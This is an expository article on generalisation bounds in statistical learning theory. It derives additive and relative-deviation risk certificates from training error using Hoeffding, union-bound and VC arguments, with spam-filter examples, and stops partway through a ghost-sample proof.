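# Upper limits on true risk from training error: inverting generalisation bounds, and the quadratic form for small error

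## Training error, true error and what a confidence level promises

A generalisation bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits how far a predictor's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. It usually caps the probability of a gap of a given size. Fixing the probability and solving for the gap gives a *risk certificate*, an upper limit on the error on new data that can be computed from the training set alone. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, dates the theory to the late 1960s and calls it purely theoretical until the 1990s, when it led to new learning algorithms. Certificates vary considerably in tightness, especially for predictors that make few training mistakes, but they use the same few definitions and inequalities.

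A predictor h takes an input, such as an email, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A *loss* function scores that label against the correct one. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The *true risk* R(h) is the expected loss on a new example from the data distribution, so for 0-1 loss it is the probability of an error. We cannot observe it because we do not know the distribution. We can compute the *empirical risk* R̂(h), which is the average loss of the same predictor on the n training examples. For example, if a spam filter misclassifies 100 of its 10,000 training emails, then n = 10,000 and R̂ = 0.01, and we want to know how large R could be.

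Any answer requires assumptions about where the emails came from. The standard assumptions are that the training examples are drawn independently from a single distribution (i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed") and that future examples come from the same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that the bounds are not valid when these assumptions fail. His example is a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and applied to Twitter. Although both are in English, one can infer little about the model's error on Twitter from its training error on the newspaper.

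### A predictor chosen before the data

Suppose first that the spam filter already existed before anyone collected the 10,000 emails. Each email is then like one toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with probability R, and R̂ is the fraction of tosses that landed that way. On average R̂ equals R. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it falls well short:

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The bound holds for every ε > 0 and any loss between 0 and 1. The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. It applies this to the exponential of λ times the summed deviations, for some λ > 0. Independence turns the mean of that exponential into a product of n factors, Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by e^(λ²/8), and choosing λ = 4ε minimises the resulting bound. Without independence, the mean need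 not factor into a product, and the bound can fail.

The inequality gives an upper limit on a probability, and the limit is sometimes much higher than the probability itself. The chance of at least 8 heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin is 5.5%. Markov's inequality on its own gives an upper limit of 62.5%, and Hoeffding's gives 16.5%.

For the spam filter, ε = 0.02 gives e^(−8), about 1 in 3,000. If the true risk R were 3%, a sample error of 1% or less would occur at most that often. The actual probability is far smaller, because the bound does not depend on R and must also hold at R = 1/2, where the variance is greatest. Bernstein-type inequalities remove some of this slack by using the variance of the losses.

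### Choosing the predictor by its training error

Real training runs in the other order. The data come first, and the algorithm then searches a class of candidate predictors for one with a low R̂. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, calls the earlier situation "verification" as opposed to learning, and shows the difference with coins. Toss one fair coin 10 times and the chance of 10 heads is 1 in 1,024, about 0.1%. Toss 1,000 fair coins 10 times each, and the chance that at least one of them shows 10 heads is

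1 − (1 − 1/1024)^1000 ≈ 0.62

(Abu-Mostafa rounds it to 63%.) Each coin can represent a predictor that guesses at random, and each head a correct guess. All 1,000 predictors have a true risk of 0.5, but more often than not, at least one has a training error of zero on 10 examples, and a search for the lowest training error will find it. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each coin separately, but it does not apply to the coin that did best, because which coin that is depends on the tosses.

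In a rich enough class, a function can have low training error and high true risk without any luck. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has zero training error on any sample where identical inputs have identical labels, whatever its true risk. In *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi construct the extreme case, a function that gives the correct label on every training example and the wrong label everywhere else. A class of all functions contains such a function for every possible sample, and the gap between its true and empirical risk is 1.

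A sample is bad for a predictor if R̂ falls short of R by ε or more on that sample. Hoeffding's inequality shows that bad samples are improbable for each predictor. But different predictors have different bad samples, so the sample actually drawn can be good for most of the class and bad for exactly the predictor that the search returns. A *uniform bound* solves this problem because it holds for all predictors in the class at once, including whichever one the algorithm selects.

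For a finite class the *union bound* supplies it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M predictors in the class H, then,

P(some h in H has R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ M e^(−2nε²)

For n = 10,000 the right-hand side comes to the following.

| Gap ε | 1 predictor | 1,000 predictors | 1,000,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | above 1 | above 1 |
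| 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.34 | above 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.00000002 | 0.00002 | 0.015 |

An entry above 1 gives no information. Widening the gap from 0.02 to 0.03 more than offsets an increase from a thousand candidates to a million, because the exponential shrinks so fast.

The sum need not weight all predictors equally. Seldin calls the permitted failure probability a "confidence budget", and one may give larger shares of it to predictors that look promising beforehand. One must set the shares before seeing the data, so one cannot give the whole budget to the function that the algorithm returned, though Bousquet and colleagues note that this is tempting.

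Selection biases the error on any data set used to choose a classifier, including a test set. Seldin imagines a researcher who tunes a nearest-neighbour classifier, measures its error on a reserved test set, dislikes the result, then tries a neural network and keeps it because its test error is lower. The network's test error is biased because the researcher used it to make the choice. With two candidates the effect is slight (the union bound doubles the failure probability), but it can be much larger on a leaderboard with thousands of entries. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, makes the same correction for small neuroimaging samples. Besides bounds for a fixed predictor, he computes a uniform bound for linear classifiers as a conservative benchmark for the case where the same data both fit and test the classifier.

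A uniform bound must hold for the worst predictor in the class, so it may well be loose for the one an algorithm returns. Vapnik's overview gives a partial reason for requiring uniformity anyway. Minimising training error is consistent if, as the sample grows, both the true and the training error of the selected predictor approach the lowest true risk in the class. This happens if and only if the empirical risks converge uniformly over the class, in the one-sided sense used here. That result concerns the limit of large samples, and at n = 10,000 a uniform bound can still be much too pessimistic about the selected predictor.

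### Counting an infinite class by its labelings

Most classes of interest are infinite, so M is infinite and the bound M e^(−2nε²) is useless as it stands. For finite classes, the bound is looser than necessary because the union bound adds the probabilities of the bad sets as if the sets never overlapped. In fact, two nearly identical filters have training errors far from their true errors on nearly the same samples.

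A spam filter might compute a single score x for each email and flag the email when x is at least some cut-off t. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but on n training emails with distinct scores they produce only n + 1 labellings, one for each position of t among the scores. Cut-offs between the same two neighbouring scores produce the same labels and so have the same R̂. The training labels can help to choose among these n + 1 groups of cut-offs, but not within a group.

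The *growth function* S(n) is the largest number of distinct labelings that the class can produce on any n points. For thresholds, S(n) = n + 1. For intervals on the line, where the filter flags scores between a and b, S(n) = 1 + n(n + 1)/2, because there are n(n + 1)/2 ways to choose the first and last flagged points, plus one labeling with no point flagged. At n = 10,000, thresholds give 10,001 labelings and intervals give 50,005,001. The total number of possible labelings is 2^10,000, which has 3,011 digits.

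The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can give a single point either label but cannotlabel the left of two points spam and the right one not spam. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can flag the outer two of three points without also flagging the middle one. Bousquet and colleagues give two more examples. Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, which grows with the number of parameters. But the family sgn(sin(tx)) has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, so the number of parameters is not a reliable substitute for VC dimension.

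*Sauer's lemma*, which Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved independently, connects the two notions. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, then

S(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. A class can therefore produce all 2^n labelings for every n, or its growth function is at most polynomial beyond d points; nothing lies in between. For thresholds and intervals the sum of binomial coefficients is exact. The simpler form (en/d)^d overshoots somewhat, giving about 185 million for intervals at n = 10,000 instead of 50 million.

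One cannot just write S(n) in place of M. The groups of equivalent predictors depend on the sample, and the union bound needs a list that does not. The usual proof brings in a second, imaginary sample of n further examples. If some predictor has a true risk at least ε above its error on the real sample, then with probability at least one half its error on the imaginary sample is at least ε/2 above it too (for gaps large enough to matter). So it suffices to compare two finite samples. Draw all 2n examples together and only then split them at random into halves. Before the split the class has at most S(2n) labelings, a finite list, and for each of them a split with that much imbalance has probability at most e^(−nε²/8). In Seldin's version this gives

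P(some h in H has R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ 2 S(2n) e^(−nε²/8)

The detour makes the exponent one-sixteenth of Hoeffding's, so a gap has to be four times as wide to produce the same exponential factor. With 10,000 examples and the threshold class, the right-hand side is about 0.0006 at ε = 0.12. For a finite list of 20,001 predictors, it is already below that at ε = 0.03.

If the class can produce every labeling, a more careful proof will not give a useful bound. Seldin's example is the class of all rules for guessing, from a student's ID number, whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. With 2n students there are 2^(2n) rules. For any n observed students, one of these rules fits perfectly but does no better than chance on the rest, so its expected true risk is at least 1/4. The union bound for this class is 2^(2n) e^(−2nε²), which drops below 1 only when ε exceeds √(ln 2), about 0.83.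 Any upper limit on the true risk derived from it is therefore above 0.83, whereas tossing a coin gives a risk of 0.5.

A limit on true risk is *vacuous* if it is no better than the trivial limit, which is 1 for any error rate or, by a stricter standard, the error of random guessing. A vacuous limit can still be correct. If the risk is 0.25, limits of 0.83 and 1.4 are both correct, though Gorriz's implementation would cut the second back to 1. The term is common in work on neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes classical parameter counting as often vacuous for modern deep networks, and *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes uniform bounds over a network's full parameter space the same way.

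### What the probability ranges over

The user chooses the *confidence parameter* δ, which is the allowed probability that a certificate is false. The confidence level is 1 − δ. A smaller δ gives a larger, more cautious limit, but the increase is usually mild. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) notes that δ enters a typical bound of this kind only through its logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 7.6.

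A certificate normally reads "with probability at least 1 − δ, R is at most U", where U is the computed limit. The probability is over draws of the training sample. For a fixed predictor, R is a constant, while R̂ and therefore U vary from one sample to the next. When the algorithm selects the predictor, R(h) varies too, but only because a different sample can lead to a different h. Seldin uses the conventional wording but cautions against reading it, when δ = 0.05, as a claim that R is uncertain and has a 95% chance of lying below U. If 1,000 teams each drew their own 10,000 emails, trained a filter and computed a certificate with δ = 0.05, we should expect at most 50 of the certificates to be false, but no team could tell whether its own was one of them.

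The confidence level 1 − δ is therefore not a posterior probability, meaning a degree of belief about this filter given its data. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the emails, so that every filter has R = 0.5. On a few unlucky samples, the certificate will still put R at no more than, say, 0.4, and given such a sample, the probability that the certificate is true is zero. The theorem guarantees only that such samples make up at most 5% of all samples. Turning this guarantee into a probability about the filter would require a prior distribution over the ways the world might generate emails, which the bound does not use.

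The guarantee also does not cover a certificate selected for being the lowest of several. Suppose a company trains 20 filters on 20 separate samples, computes a certificate for each with δ = 0.05, and publishes only the lowest. The union bound on the probability that the published certificate is false is then 20 × 0.05 = 1, which provides no guarantee. Van der Laan describes a remedy for a family of estimators: divide the failure probability among them beforehand, which here gives each filter 0.0025.

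## Solving a uniform bound for the risk: the additive certificate

The union bound for a finite class takes a gap ε and limits the probability that some predictor exceeds it. Someone who wants to know how bad a spam filter could be needs the reverse: fix the acceptable probability at δ and find the gap. Write |H| for the number of predictors in the class. As ε grows, |H| e^(−2nε²) falls steadily, so only one positive ε makes it equal to δ:

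|H| e^(−2nε²) = δ

2nε² = ln|H| + ln(1/δ)

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The *complexity term* K = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n is the price of the class and the confidence per training example, and ε = √(K/2). On at most a fraction δ of samples does any predictor have a gap this large. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(K/2) for every h in H

This is the *additive certificate*. Bousquet and colleagues give the general rule that if P(X > t) ≤ F(t), then with probability at least 1 − δ, X is at most F⁻¹(δ). Here X is the largest gap in the class. Inverting the tail bound does not weaken it, because the bound and the certificate are the same inequality, with t fixed in the first and δ in the second.

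Because the bound is uniform, it holds even if the algorithm did not find the lowest training error. The same margin applies to a filter from a search that stopped early, or to one the team chose because it runs fast.

Suppose the spam filter consists of 20 on/off rules, such as "flag messages with attachments from unknown senders", which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.863 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so K = 0.001686 and the margin is 0.0290. If the chosen setting misclassifies 100 of the 10,000 training emails, its true risk is at most 0.0390. For a filter chosen before seeing the data, |H| = 1 and the margin would be 0.0122, so searching a million settings adds less than 0.017 to the margin.

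Bousquet and colleagues interpret the logarithm of |H| as the number of bits needed to specify one predictor. Each further switch adds one bit, or about 0.00007 to K. In *Learning Theory*, Domke uses this bit count to treat linear classifiers as a finite class. Ten weights stored as 32-bit numbers allow at most 2^320 classifiers, which gives a margin of 0.106 for our n and δ. The count is legitimate, though Domke finds it "somehow distasteful" to bring in the computer's finite precision only when it is convenient.

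Domke also measured how loose the finite-class bound is. He took 50 random linear classifiers in five dimensions, drew 5,000 samples of 50 examples, and recorded the largest difference between true and empirical risk in each sample. The median was about 0.138, whereas the bound at δ = 0.5 gives 0.230. The bound was relatively tighter at small δ, where one would normally use it.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) still uses this form, defining a generalisation bound as a limit of R̂ plus a function of n and δ. The three bounds it uses to certify neural networks each replace ln|H| under the square root with a different measure of complexity.

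### The certificate for a VC class

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, set out to judge the probabilities of a whole class of events from one sample. For an infinite class, the growth function S takes over the role of |H|. Abu-Mostafa uses the version

P(some h in H has |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε) ≤ 4 S(2n) e^(−nε²/8)

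Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving as before gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((8/n) ln(4 S(2n)/δ)) for every h in H

The leading factor is 4 instead of Seldin's 2 because this version also limits how far the training error can exceed the true risk. The factor is inside a logarithm, so the change has little effect. For the threshold class with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.107 with the 4 and 0.104 with the 2.

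If one knows only the VC dimension d, Sauer's lemma allows (2en/d)^d in place of S(2n). This can make the margin much larger, so it is better to count the predictors when possible. For example, a class that labels d points in every possible way contains at least 2^d predictors, so the 2^20 filter settings have VC dimension at most 20. Using that fact alone gives a margin of 0.36, more than twelve times the 0.0290 obtained by counting the settings.

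The VC margin is even larger with few examples. In *Sample and Model Complexity*, Chan (2020) calculates margins for d = 1 and δ = 0.1. The margin is 0.848 with 100 examples, which he calls "close to useless", and 0.301 with 1,000.

One can also fix the margin and solve for n. For a finite class this takes one line:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

To bring the margin of the 20-rule filter down to 0.01 takes 84,294 emails. For a VC class, n appears on both sides, because S(2n) grows with n:

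n ≥ (8/ε²) ln(4 S(2n)/δ)

Chan solves the bound for n by iteration, with d = 3, ε = δ = 0.1 and (2n)^3 + 1 as the upper limit on S(2n). Putting n = 1,000 on the right-hand side gives 21,193, putting that back in gives about 28,500, and after a few more rounds the value settles near 29,300, which Chan rounds to 30,000. He calls this an overestimate and repeats a rule of thumb, also in Abu-Mostafa's lectures, of ten examples per unit of VC dimension. Here that means 30 examples, a thousand times fewer. But that few examples provide no certificate, because the margin is then about 2.

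### The price of confidence and of precision

For the 20-rule filter, a smaller δ has the following effect.

| δ | Margin at n = 10,000 | Emails needed for a margin of 0.0290 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0290 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0322 | 12,321 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0372 | 16,418 |

Reducing the permitted failure probability 50,000-fold widens the margin by only 28%, because the tail probability falls exponentially in 2nε². Each tenfold reduction in the tail probability requires 2nε² to grow by ln 10, about 2.3, whatever its current size. With the margin held at 0.0290, each such reduction takes 1,366 more emails.

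Narrowing the margin takes many more additional examples than raising the confidence, as Domke notes. The exponent depends on n and ε only through the product nε², so halving ε requires four times as many examples. The 20-rule filter needs 40,000 emails for a margin of 0.0145 and a million for 0.0029. For VC classes the increase is slightly more than fourfold, because S(2n) also grows with n. Halving the margin of the threshold class takes about 44,000 examples, whereas a fourfold increase would be 40,000.

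In *Statistical Learning Theory*, Hajek and Raginsky (2019) use the same contrast to separate easy learning problems from hard ones. In an easy problem, the required sample size grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and in log(1/δ).

The risk bound grows only slowly as δ shrinks, which also makes the union bound practical, since dividing δ equally among a million predictors makes the failure probability allowed for each a million times smaller. But a δ of one in a million is of little value if next month's spam is much more likely than that to come from a different distribution.

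### What to fix before seeing the data

The proof treats the class, the loss and δ as constants. If any of them depends on the sample, some step fails.

The class must be fixed before the team looks at the training emails. Suppose the team sees that 12 of the 20 rules catch almost no spam in those emails and switches them off for good. It then searches the remaining 2^8 = 256 settings and computes a margin of 0.0207. This margin is invalid because the union bound adds up probabilities over a fixed list of predictors, and a different sample could have produced a different list. The sum has to include every setting that could have been on some list. If the team had decided beforehand to switch on at most eight rules, without specifying which, it could have counted 263,950 settings and claimed a margin of 0.0278. In the extreme case, the team declares after training that the class contains only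 the trained filter, and the formula gives a margin of 0.0122 whatever the true risk.

Some bounds hold for classes that do depend on the data. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024), for example, covers the set of all parameter values that a network passes through in training. These bounds need a different proof, and putting the size of the final set into the formula for K does not produce them.

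Hoeffding's inequality applies to the function that assigns a loss to each labelled example, which depends on both the predictor and the loss function. Suppose the team finds that most of its filter's mistakes are on newsletters and decides that newsletters should not count. R̂ falls, but the new losses can no longer be treated as independent, because the team chose the loss function for its low average on this sample. The bound can allow for this choice if the team counts the possible loss functions as well as the predictors. If the team had listed ten categories of email beforehand and allowed itself to exclude any combination of them, there would be 1,024 possible loss functions, and the margin would be 0.0345 instead of 0.0290.

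### Choosing δ afterwards

Fixing δ matters, even though the same R̂ yields a certificate at every level. Suppose a company wants to advertise an error rate of at most 5%, and looks for the smallest δ at which the certificate supports that claim. With a training error of 2%, the margin can be 0.03, which corresponds to δ = 0.016. With a training error of 1.28%, the company can advertise the same 5% at δ = 0.000001. If the filter's true risk is 5.1%, the claim is false in both cases, however small δ is.

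The same mistake is common in hypothesis testing, where the level is the permitted probability of rejecting a true hypothesis. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, point out that a researcher willing to reject at any level up to 0.10 has an error rate of 0.10, whatever level she reports. The same is true of certificates, because a smaller δ gives a higher limit, so if the published certificate is false, the one at 0.10 would have been false too. The company can therefore always report the largest δ it would have accepted, but it then gets no credit for a low training error.

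Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, calculate the effect on error when a field has two standard levels, 0.005 and 0.05, and a researcher reports the stricter one whenever her result passes it. If the hypothesis is true, every rejection she reports is an error. Dividing the probability that she reports each level by that level and adding the results gives 0.005/0.005 + 0.045/0.05 = 1.9, whereas a valid test gives at most 1. If she may choose any level up to some cap, the total is infinite. They add that confidence intervals lose their validity in the same way.

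A union bound over a grid of levels brings the average penalty back to at most 1, where a false certificate at level δ has penalty 1/δ and a true one has penalty 0. The company chooses m levels before seeing the data, computes the certificate for each level δ using δ/m in place of δ, and reports it as δ. The penalty at the level the company picks is at most the sum of the penalties at all m levels. Each level contributes at most (δ/m) × (1/δ) = 1/m to the mean of that sum, so the mean penalty is at most 1 however the company picks. This adds (ln m)/n to K.

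Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, use a mean charge of this kind to define validity when the level is chosen after seeing the data. If δ is fixed beforehand, this definition reduces to the ordinary guarantee. Otherwise, it does not ensure that at most 0.1% of the certificates published at δ = 0.001 are false. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes such a level-by-level guarantee as the strongest one could hope for, but adopts the weaker average guarantee instead.

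Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues also discuss α-spending, a related practice that divides a fixed total error probability among planned analyses. They object that each analysis loses considerable power and that only planned analyses are allowed. The first objection matters little for certificates, because dividing the error probability loosens the bound only logarithmically. The second also applies to the grid.

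One can avoid the grid with an *e-value*, a non-negative quantity whose mean is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains how e-values give a form of error control at levels that depend on the data. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality already contains such a quantity. For a fixed λ > 0, Hoeffding's lemma implies that

exp(λn(R(h) − R̂(h)) − nλ²/8)

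has a mean of at most 1 for each h, and so does its average over the class. If some predictor has a gap of K/λ + λ/8 or more, its own term is at least |H|/δ, so the average over the class is at least 1/δ. The charge for a false certificate is thus never greater than this average, at any δ, and its mean is again at most 1. The resulting certificate is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + K/λ + λ/8 for every h in H

where K uses the δ chosen afterwards. Now λ is what one must fix beforehand. For the 20-rule filter, λ = 0.116 gives the smallest margin at δ = 0.05.

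| δ | Fixed before the data | Picked afterwards from these three levels | Picked afterwards without restriction, λ = 0.116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0290 | 0.0300 | 0.0290 |
| 0.001 | 0.0322 | 0.0331 | 0.0324 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0372 | 0.0379 | 0.0384 |

Being free to choose δ therefore loosens the bound only slightly, provided that one accepts the averaged guarantee. Adjusting λ to the chosen δ would turn the last column into the first and bring back the original fault. Gorriz likewise warns against "silently" minimising over a parameter λ in his PAC-Bayes bound after seeing the data, and says to use a union bound, a grid or a theorem that permits the choice.

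### The same margin at every training error

The margin √(K/2) depends on n, |H| and δ, but not on R̂. A filter setting that misclassifies 40% of the 10,000 training emails gets a limit of 0.4290. One that misclassifies none gets a limit of 0.0290, which allows a true error rate of up to 290 mistakes per 10,000 emails.

The cause is the slack already noted in Hoeffding's inequality, which always allows for the largest possible variance, the one at R = 0.5. For 0-1 loss the variance is R(1 − R), which is 0.25 at R = 0.5 but only 0.028 at R = 0.029. Domke plots the inequality against exact binomial probabilities and finds the bound "not bad" at a mean of 0.5 but far too high at 0.1.

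Exact binomial probabilities for the 20-rule filter show that the bound is much looser at a training error of zero than at 40%. If a setting has a true risk of 0.4290, the chance that it misclassifies at most 40% of 10,000 emails is about 2 in a billion. Multiplying by the 2^20 settings gives 0.002, about a twentieth of the permitted 0.05. If a setting has a true risk of 0.0290, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.971^10,000, or about 10^(−128). Multiplying by 2^20 gives about 10^(−122), so at a training error of zero the limit could be far lower for the same δ.

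## Why the gap shrinks when the error is small

Hoeffding's inequality always allows for the largest possible variance of 0-1 loss, which occurs at R = 0.5. The actual variance is R(1 − R), which is at most R, so it is small when the risk is small. The standard deviation of R̂ over n independent examples is √(R(1 − R)/n). With 10,000 emails, this is 0.005 at R = 0.5 but only 0.0003 at R = 0.001.

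### Two sharper inequalities for one predictor

*Bernstein's inequality* takes the variance into account. For a predictor chosen before the data, whose loss lies between 0 and 1 and has variance σ²,

P(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 2t/3))

The *multiplicative Chernoff bound* uses R in place of the variance:

P(R̂ ≤ R − t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2R))

Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2nt²) for the same event, so the Chernoff bound is smaller whenever R is below 1/4.

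The proof follows that of Hoeffding's inequality but bounds each of the n factors differently. Each factor is the mean of e^(λ(R − ℓ)), where ℓ is the loss on one example. The proof uses the inequality e^(−λℓ) ≤ 1 − λℓ + λ²ℓ²/2 in place of Hoeffding's lemma. Since ℓ is between 0 and 1, ℓ² is at most ℓ, so the mean of the right-hand side is at most 1 − λR + λ²R/2. Each factor is therefore at most e^(λ²R/2), and choosing λ = t/R gives the bound.

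If a filter has a true risk of 3%, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a training error of 1% or less on 10,000 emails to 1 in 3,000. Bernstein's inequality lowers this limit to about 5 × 10^(−25), and the Chernoff bound lowers it to about 10^(−29). The exact binomial probability is lower still, about 10^(−41).

The next table fixes the probability at 5% instead. Each entry in the last three columns is a value that R − R̂ exceeds on at most 5% of samples of 10,000 emails.

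| True risk R | Standard deviation of R̂ | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0122 | 0.0123 | 0.0173 |
| 0.1 | 0.0030 | 0.0122 | 0.0074 | 0.0077 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0122 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0122 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |

In the last two rows, Hoeffding's gap is larger than R, so the inequality excludes no possible value of R̂, which cannot be negative. Bernstein's inequality and the Chernoff bound nearly agree for small R, where R(1 − R) is close to R. Bernstein's inequality can be tighter for losses other than 0-1 loss, because these can have a high mean and a low variance. For instance, a loss of 0.3 on every example has zero variance.

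### Dividing the gap by √R

The Chernoff bound suggests measuring the gap on a different scale. Since the standard deviation of R̂ is at most √(R/n), the ratio (R − R̂)/√R has a standard deviation of at most 1/√n, whatever the value of R. This ratio is the *relative deviation*. Setting t = ε√R in the Chernoff bound makes R disappear from the right-hand side:

P((R − R̂)/√R ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−nε²/2)

For a finite class, the union bound multiplies this by |H|. Setting the result equal to δ gives ε = √(2K), so with probability at least 1 − δ,

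R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √(2K R(h)) for every h in H

For the 20-rule spam filter, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, √(2K) is 0.058. At R = 0.5, the relative inequality allows a gap of 0.0411, which is worse than the additive margin of 0.0290. The two are equal at R = 1/4, and at R = 0.01 the relative inequality allows only 0.0058. Below R = 2K, about 0.0034, the permitted gap exceeds R, so the inequality holds for any training error. The unknown R appears on both sides, so one still has to solve for it to get a certificate.

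Dividing the gap by R itself would give an even stronger bound, but it fails for predictors with very small risk. A filter with R = 1/(2n) makes no mistakes on about 60% of samples, and on all of those (R − R̂)/R equals 1. Adding a constant ν > 0 to the denominator avoids this problem. *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means* (Bartlett and Lugosi, 1998) quotes such a bound from Haussler, who improved on Pollard. It divides the gap by R + R̂ + ν, and its exponent is −nνε²/8.

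The user must choose ν in advance, and a poor choice makes the limit on the gap needlessly large. Panchenko (2002), in *Some Extensions of an Inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis*, compares a later bound of this type with division by √R. For predictors whose risk is well above ν, the bound that uses ν gives a limit larger by a factor of about √(R/ν). With ν = 0.001, the limit for a filter with a 10% error rate would be about ten times as large as necessary. Division by √R works at all levels of risk and doesn't require choosing a constant.

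### The theorem for infinite classes

For an infinite class of classifiers under 0-1 loss, the uniform version is

P(sup (R(h) − R̂(h))/√R(h) > ε) ≤ 4 E[S_H(2n)] e^(−nε²/4)

The supremum, sup, is over all h in H. S_H(2n) is the number of distinct labelings that the class produces on 2n randomly drawn points, and E averages it over the draw. This average is at most the growth function S(2n), so one can always use S(2n) instead. Doing so and fixing the right-hand side at δ gives the form in which Panchenko states the result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

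R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ 2√(R(h) (ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n) for every h in H

For the threshold class, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.0756√R, which is 0.0535 at R = 0.5 and 0.0076 at R = 0.01. The additive margin for the same class is at least 0.104 at every R. So for this class the relative version is tighter even for bad predictors, whereas the finite-class relative version is looser than the additive one above R = 1/4.

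The additive inequality came first, in the 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Bartlett and Lugosi object that it "fails to capture the phenomenon" that predictors with small risk also have small deviations. They credit the relative version to a 1974 book in Russian by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and its present constants to *A result of Vapnik with applications* by Anthony and Shawe-Taylor (1993), whose short proof they call beautiful. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri found earlier proofs incorrect or incomplete, so they proved both directions of the inequality in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013), then used the result to derive bounds for unbounded losses.

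*A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) calls the relative form the strongest version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequalities and extends it from sets to a family of real-valued functions. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) improves the additive version. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation and an explicit limit on its error, which gives better constants for moderate deviations.

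### The proof

Like the proof of the additive bound, this proof compares the real sample with an imaginary second sample of n examples, often called a *ghost sample*. We write R̂′ for a predictor's error on the ghost sample.

**From the true risk to the ghost sample.** Suppose that some filter has R − R̂ > ε√R on the real sample. Since R̂ cannot be negative, R > ε√R, and therefore R > ε². We may assume that nε² > 1, because otherwise the right-hand side of the theorem is at least 4e^(−1/4), about 3.1, and there is nothing to prove. The filter's expected number of mistakes on the ghost sample, nR, is then above 1. A binomial variable with a mean above 1 reaches its mean with probability greater than 1/4, so R̂′ is at least R with that probability. When it is,

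(R̂′ − R̂)/√(½(R̂ + R̂′ + 1/n)) > ε

The left-hand side increases with R̂′ and decreases with R̂, so the least favourable case is R̂′ = R with R̂ just below R − ε√R. In that case, the numerator is ε√R and the quantity under the root is R − ½(ε√R − 1/n), which is less than R because ε√R > ε² > 1/n.

Because the ghost sample is independent of the real one, the inequality between the two samples holds with conditional probability above 1/4 whenever the real sample is bad for some filter. The probability of a bad real sample is therefore at most 4 times the probability of that inequality, so it is enough to bound the latter.

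Real and ghost examples come from the same distribution, so swapping a real example with the ghost example in the same position leaves all probabilities unchanged. For each of the n pairs, we toss a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands heads. If we then hold the 2n examples fixed, the only randomness left is in the coins.

For a given filter, let aᵢ be 1 if it misclassifies the i-th real example and 0 otherwise, and let bᵢ be the same for the i-th ghost example. After the swaps, R̂′ − R̂ is 1/n times the sum of the terms ±(bᵢ − aᵢ), where the coin flips determine the signs. The denominator depends only on T, the total number of mistakes on all 2n examples, and swapping does not change T.

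**Hoeffding's inequality, conditional on the points.** For a sum with random signs, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(Σ ±(bᵢ − aᵢ) > s) ≤ exp(−s²/(2 Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²))

For the ratio to exceed ε, the sum must exceed s = nε√((T + 1)/(2n)). Substituting this value makes the exponent

−nε²(T + 1)/(4 Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

Because aᵢ and bᵢ are each 0 or 1,

(bᵢ − aᵢ)² = aᵢ + bᵢ − 2aᵢbᵢ ≤ aᵢ + bᵢ

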